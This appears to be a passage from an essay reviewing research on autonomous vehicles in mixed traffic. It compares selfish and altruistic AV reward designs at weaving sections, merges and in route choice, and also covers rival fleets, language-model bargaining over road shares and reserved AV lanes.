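In one of their extra tests, Mu and colleagues retrained the AVs without either platoon term in the reward, leaving speed, safety and the lane-change penalty. The share in platoons fell from 88 to 73 per cent, not far above the share under random order, and each AV changed lanes about five times per run instead of twice. This suggests that rewarding speed, even as a team, does little to bring AVs together. The AVs still shared a reward, so the test doesn't show the effect of selfishness.

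### Ramps and the limits of a good example

A ring road has no ramps, and drivers on a real motorway get in each other's way most at ramps. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, by Wang, He and Li, models a weaving section, where an entrance and an exit are so close together that joining and leaving vehicles cross paths. A driver going straight on in the lane beside the ramps can stay among the crossing vehicles or move over to the next lane. Moving over delays the vehicles already in the next lane and those trying to reach the exit. When drivers consider only their own delay, too many of them move over in the cases the model covers.

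The AVs in this model serve the system. A central controller decides how many of them stay, with the aim of minimising everyone's total delay, and the HVs then choose whichever option is quicker for them. Suppose 100 vehicles face the choice. If all are HVs, 60 stay, but total delay would be lowest if 70 did. (These numbers are invented, but they match the thresholds in one of the paper's examples.)

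| AVs among the 100 | AVs that stay | HVs that stay | Total that stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 65 | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| 70 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| 90 | 70 | 0 | 70 |

For each AV that stays to help, one HV takes the opportunity to move over, so total delay is the same with 60 AVs as with none. Another AV reduces delay only when no HVs are left in the lane, and delay stops falling once 70 vehicles stay. The penetration rate here is the share of AVs among drivers who can choose whether to stay or move over, not among all traffic.

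Between the two thresholds, the AVs reduce total delay by staying in what is now the slower lane while every HV uses the faster one. Self-interested AVs would move over too, until the number of vehicles staying fell back to 60. In this model, they would leave total delay at its all-human level at any penetration rate, so the weaving section is the clearest case for giving AVs a goal other than their own speed.

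The AVs may reduce delay only slightly, however. Wang and colleagues publish formulas and fitted coefficients from which the reduction can be calculated. If the surrounding traffic is split equally among entering, exiting and through vehicles, the thresholds are 59 and 62 per cent, and total delay falls by about 0.1 per cent. If 20 per cent of the vehicles are entering, 20 per cent exiting and 60 per cent driving through, the thresholds are 72 and 82 per cent, and delay falls by 1.8 per cent.

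AVs that are only partly altruistic reduce delay less. Wang and colleagues also model several types of vehicle, each giving different weights to its own delay and everyone's. At most one type then has no preference between the two lanes, and delay stays constant as long as the same type has no preference. With several types, delay therefore falls in steps as the share of AVs rises. In one comparison, the first improvement came at about 75 per cent AVs instead of 65. Partly altruistic AVs also never brought delay as low as fully altruistic ones did.

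The model's costs rise in proportion to traffic, and the researchers say it suits free-flowing roads better than queues. It also treats AVs and HVs as equally large obstacles, so it has no type sensitivity or cooperation surplus. The ring-road argument concerns dense traffic in which the order of the vehicles matters. A motorway has both free-flowing and dense traffic, sometimes within a mile of each other, and AVs that do well in one by acting in their own interest might not help in the other.

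### Making room for a merging vehicle

A more direct test compares selfish and altruistic learners at a merge. Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, trained a small group of AVs with the reward

reward = cos φ × own utility + sin φ × utility of others

The angle φ sets how much weight an autonomous vehicle gives to others' interests relative to its own, from only its own at 0 degrees to only others' at 90 degrees. The autonomous vehicles drove on a motorway among human-driven ones while another vehicle tried to merge from a ramp.

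With egoistic AVs, a human-driven vehicle failed to merge in most of the test runs. Even an automated merging vehicle, which took more risks, failed more than a third of the time. When all the AVs were altruistic, failures fell to 12.2 per cent. In a typical success, one AV slowed down and changed lanes to open a gap while the others sped up. An intermediate φ worked best, so AVs helped traffic most when they kept some interest in their own progress.

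These results exaggerate the harm that egoists do. Vehicles in the simulation can't stop, so every failed merge ends in a crash at the end of the ramp, where a real driver would brake and wait. The researchers also designed the scenes so that no AV could make enough room by itself. The reward for a successful merge was about ten times as large as the other reward terms. *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (2021) describes a related experiment in which the merging vehicle travelled about twice as far when the AVs were altruistic, again largely because it managed to merge.

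These experiments can also support the case for self-interest. With altruistic AVs, both HVs and AVs travelled further on average than with egoistic ones, even though some AVs slowed down. A company that owned all the AVs would therefore choose the altruistic policy for the sake of its own passengers. A single altruistic AV would achieve little, since merging failed in 74.4 per cent of runs when Toghi and colleagues made only one AV altruistic. The situation resembles a Stag Hunt, which again favours a fleet that changes its policy all at once.

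### Courtesy that invites abuse

Human drivers can learn to take advantage of cars that give way. *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (2026) simulates human drivers who cut in ahead of passive AVs because they can rely on the AVs to yield. Each cut-in makes the vehicles behind brake, and in weaving sections this can start congestion even where the road doesn't narrow. The paper recommends that AVs sometimes refuse to yield. It assumes that all human drivers are equally rational and equally ready to exploit AVs, which makes the effect stronger than it would be among real drivers. Still, people did cut in closer ahead of Waymo's cars in the recordings described earlier.

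An AV that tries to maintain its own speed would sometimes refuse to give way, so some selfishness may protect the traffic behind it. But a selfish AV refuses whenever giving way would delay it, even when the other driver is about to run out of road.

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic*, look for a middle way between the two. They start from each vehicle's own utility and build a score for the whole system, so that a vehicle's change of action raises its own utility exactly when it raises the system's score. Game theorists call this a potential game. The state with the highest score is then also a Nash equilibrium, so no vehicle has to make a sacrifice. In simulations, the method was safer and more efficient than other cooperative methods at every penetration rate. They also tried it with real vehicles.

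The condition guarantees an outcome that no vehicle can improve for itself by changing its behavior alone, but that outcome can still be slow. In the invented Prisoner's Dilemma, the first driver to start weaving speeds up from 50 to 55 mph, so the score must rise. It must rise again when the second driver starts weaving and speeds up from 40 to 45 mph. The score is therefore highest when both weave at 45 mph, although both could be driving at 50. Fang and colleagues largely avoid this problem because each vehicle's utility includes the time gap between it and others where their paths cross, and a larger gap benefits both vehicles. Where drivers' interests overlap less, a potential game doesn't make vehicles take one another's interests into account.

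### When altruists gain too, and when they do harm

Most of the recent experiments with altruistic learners concern the choice of route through a city, where one vehicle's effect on others is easier to measure. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, simulated commuters in the German city of Ingolstadt and the French town of Provins. HVs first settled into stable routes, and then some of them became AVs, which learned with the reward

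reward = −(own travel time) − β × (travel time added to all others)

The researchers found the second term by repeating each simulated day without a given AV and comparing everyone else's travel times. Doing this for 400 AVs over 10,000 days of training would take four million extra simulations, so they also tried computing the term only for the AVs whose choices mattered most, which worked about as well.

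In Ingolstadt, selfish AVs (β = 0) making up 40 per cent of traffic lengthened other vehicles' trips by 1.7 per cent. Adding the social term reduced this increase to 1.1 per cent and also shortened the AVs' own trips, because the selfish AVs had been delaying one another. Other drivers were still worse off than before there were any AVs, so the social reward did not produce a Pareto improvement over all-human traffic.

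The average also hides some AVs that do worse. In a test on the road network of Saint-Arnoult, *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* gave ten AVs a β of 0.3, and six of them had shorter trips than with selfish rewards. Psarou and colleagues found that when β is too large, HVs gain a little more, but the AVs and the system as a whole do worse.

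Autonomous vehicles (AVs) can increase total travel time even when their only aim is to minimise it. Yi and Wei (2026) give an example in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*. In a network of six links, total travel time rose as the share of AVs grew from zero to about 5 per cent. The AVs took a slow direct road that no human driver would choose. The human drivers then rearranged themselves over the other routes, but they saved less time than the AVs lost.

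Yi and Wei also prove that altruism changes nothing if all routes take equally long when empty, because selfish and altruistic drivers then rank the routes in the same order. If each lane of a uniform motorway counts as a route, the lanes meet this condition, and altruistic AVs would improve nothing by choosing lanes differently. But that conclusion holds only in a model where every vehicle takes up the same room and lane changes carry no penalty, which leaves out both sources of gain on the ring road. This suggests that for lane choice on a plain stretch of motorway, what an AV takes into account about headways and lane changes matters more than how altruistic it is.

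### Bargainers told to be fair

Concern for others may also help two sides agree on how to divide the road, which the bargaining model does not determine. Zhou and colleagues varied the instructions to each side in their trials with language models.

| Instructions | Trials that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| Both aggressive | 31.85% |
| Only the HV side fair | 54.81% |
| Only the AV side fair | 83.70% |
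| Both fair | 99.26% |

Aggressive bargainers agreed in 35 per cent of trials when the two classes had unequal densities, but in only 6.67 per cent when the densities were equal. The larger class has an obvious claim to more road, but neither class has a reason to concede first when their densities are equal.

How often the two sides agree depends on which side is fair. Both sides had received some facts about traffic, including that human drivers need larger safety gaps. A fair-minded HV negotiator could use this to justify keeping a large share. When Zhou and colleagues left the facts out, the agreement rate when only the HV side was fair rose from 54.81 to 70.37 per cent.

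Fair bargainers often left road unclaimed, especially without the traffic facts. They reached an agreement that used more than 80 per cent of the road in 72.59 per cent of trials with the facts and 56.30 per cent without. Under this game's rules, leaving some road unused can be better than failing to agree. With equal densities, two sides that each take 40 per cent of the road in the first round get a value of 0.40. If they fail to agree, each gets half the road after four rounds of delay, which is worth 0.33.

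On the road, the surplus from cooperation is too small to allow the same generosity. With equal numbers of vehicles and the ring-road headways, it is only 4.8 per cent of the width. If a fifth of the road is empty, at least one class has less than its minimum road share and drives slower than in fully mixed traffic. Even the aggressive bargainers, when they agreed, left an average of 4 per cent unclaimed, which is most of the surplus.

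The trials contain no vehicles, only negotiations over shares of a road, so they don't test driving. The negotiators talk, remember each other's claims and know when time is running out, while vehicles on a motorway communicate mainly by moving. The researchers also wrote the aggression and the fairness into the instructions, so the trials can't show which attitude would emerge from self-interest. All the results come from one small model, with three trials for each combination of densities.

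### Rival fleets

Unlike the ring-road AVs, real AVs will belong to several companies, each of which may give its cars a different policy. Each fleet is then a self-interested player, larger than a single car but smaller than a class of vehicles.

Geffner, Karpas and Tennenholtz (2025), in *When Competition Helps*, study fleets that choose between two roads. The first road always takes 1 unit of time. The second takes time equal to the fraction of all traffic using it, so 0.5 if half the vehicles are there. Average travel time is lowest, at 0.75, when traffic splits evenly. The next table applies their equilibrium formula to equally large fleets that choose once, each minimising the average travel time of its own cars.

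| Fleets | Traffic on the second road | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.78 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Every car for itself | 100% | 1.00 |

The larger a fleet is, the more of the delay it causes falls on its own cars, so a single owner chooses the best split of cars between roads out of self-interest alone. This supports the view that the ring road's single owner makes cooperation easier. But passengers sent along the slow road could take the wheel and switch to the fast one.

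The ranking changes if the same fleets meet every day. Each fleet starts by splitting its cars evenly between the two roads. If one sends too many down the faster road, the others do the same until it no longer gains from having deviated. Geffner and colleagues prove that this strategy can sustain the best split, with no reason for fleets or passengers to deviate, as long as every fleet has less than a quarter of the AVs and everyone cares enough about the future. A single fleet can't achieve this because it has no rivals to respond. The proof assumes that human drivers never change their routes. Fleets must also be able to detect deviations, which is easier with daily flows on two roads than with single lane changes on a busy motorway.

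Companies may also want something other than speed. *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling, 2025) models a fleet that tries to win customers from private driving. Unlike human drivers, the fleet knows in advance which of its routes will be congested. By varying its routes from day to day, it can make private driving unpredictable on every road. The fleet then benefits from making human drivers worse off, which is the opposite of collective rationality.

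These studies all concern route choice. None includes rival fleets that have learned different lane-changing policies, so nobody knows whether the ring-road result holds when a second manufacturer's vehicles are on the road. Platoons would be the first thing to check, because an AV saves road space only when it follows another AV whose signals it can use.

### Lanes reserved for AVs

An authority could skip the bargaining and separate the classes by rule. A fixed number of lanes, however, suits only certain mixtures of traffic. With the ring-road headways and steady congestion, the minimum road shares show when a reserved lane makes neither class slower than in fully mixed traffic:

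| Division of a three-lane road | Penetration rates at which neither class loses |
|---|---|
| One lane for AVs, two for HVs | 39% to 45% |
| Two lanes for AVs, one for HVs | 74% to 77% |

The HVs have too little room below each range, and the AVs have too little room above it. Letting AVs also use the other lanes, as in the earlier example, removes only the upper limits.

Simulations agree that the success of a reserved lane depends on the mix of vehicles, but they disagree about which mix works best. In *Highway Managed Lane Usage and Tolling for Mixed Traffic Flows* (2024), policies that reserved a lane for certain vehicles did badly at 40 per cent AVs because of overcrowding. They improved as AVs became more common, and above about 70 per cent gave nearly the same results as tolls that excluded nobody. In *Towards Hybrid Traffic Laws for Mixed Flow of Human-Driven Vehicles* (2025), delay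 was lowest when about 20 per cent of vehicles had access to the restricted lane. With 40 per cent or more, vehicles merged less smoothly and speeds fell along the whole road. An authority could keep to such a limit by admitting only some AVs. Both papers judge the lanes mainly by total or average delay, so a policy could score well even if it left one class of vehicle worse off.

*Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* reviews work in which reserved lanes did little for safety at merges when AVs were rare, and in which more AVs didn't always make weaving more efficient, because the AVs waited for large gaps. It also notes that human drivers in all these models follow the same rules regardless of lane layout or surrounding vehicles.

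A reserved lane solves the problem of the two equilibria, since neither class can force the other to mix, but it is rigid. The range of AV shares for a single reserved lane is about five percentage points wide, and the share on a real road could easily vary by more than that between morning and evening. Vehicles that sort themselves could adjust to such changes, if something other than a lane marking brings them to the better equilibrium.
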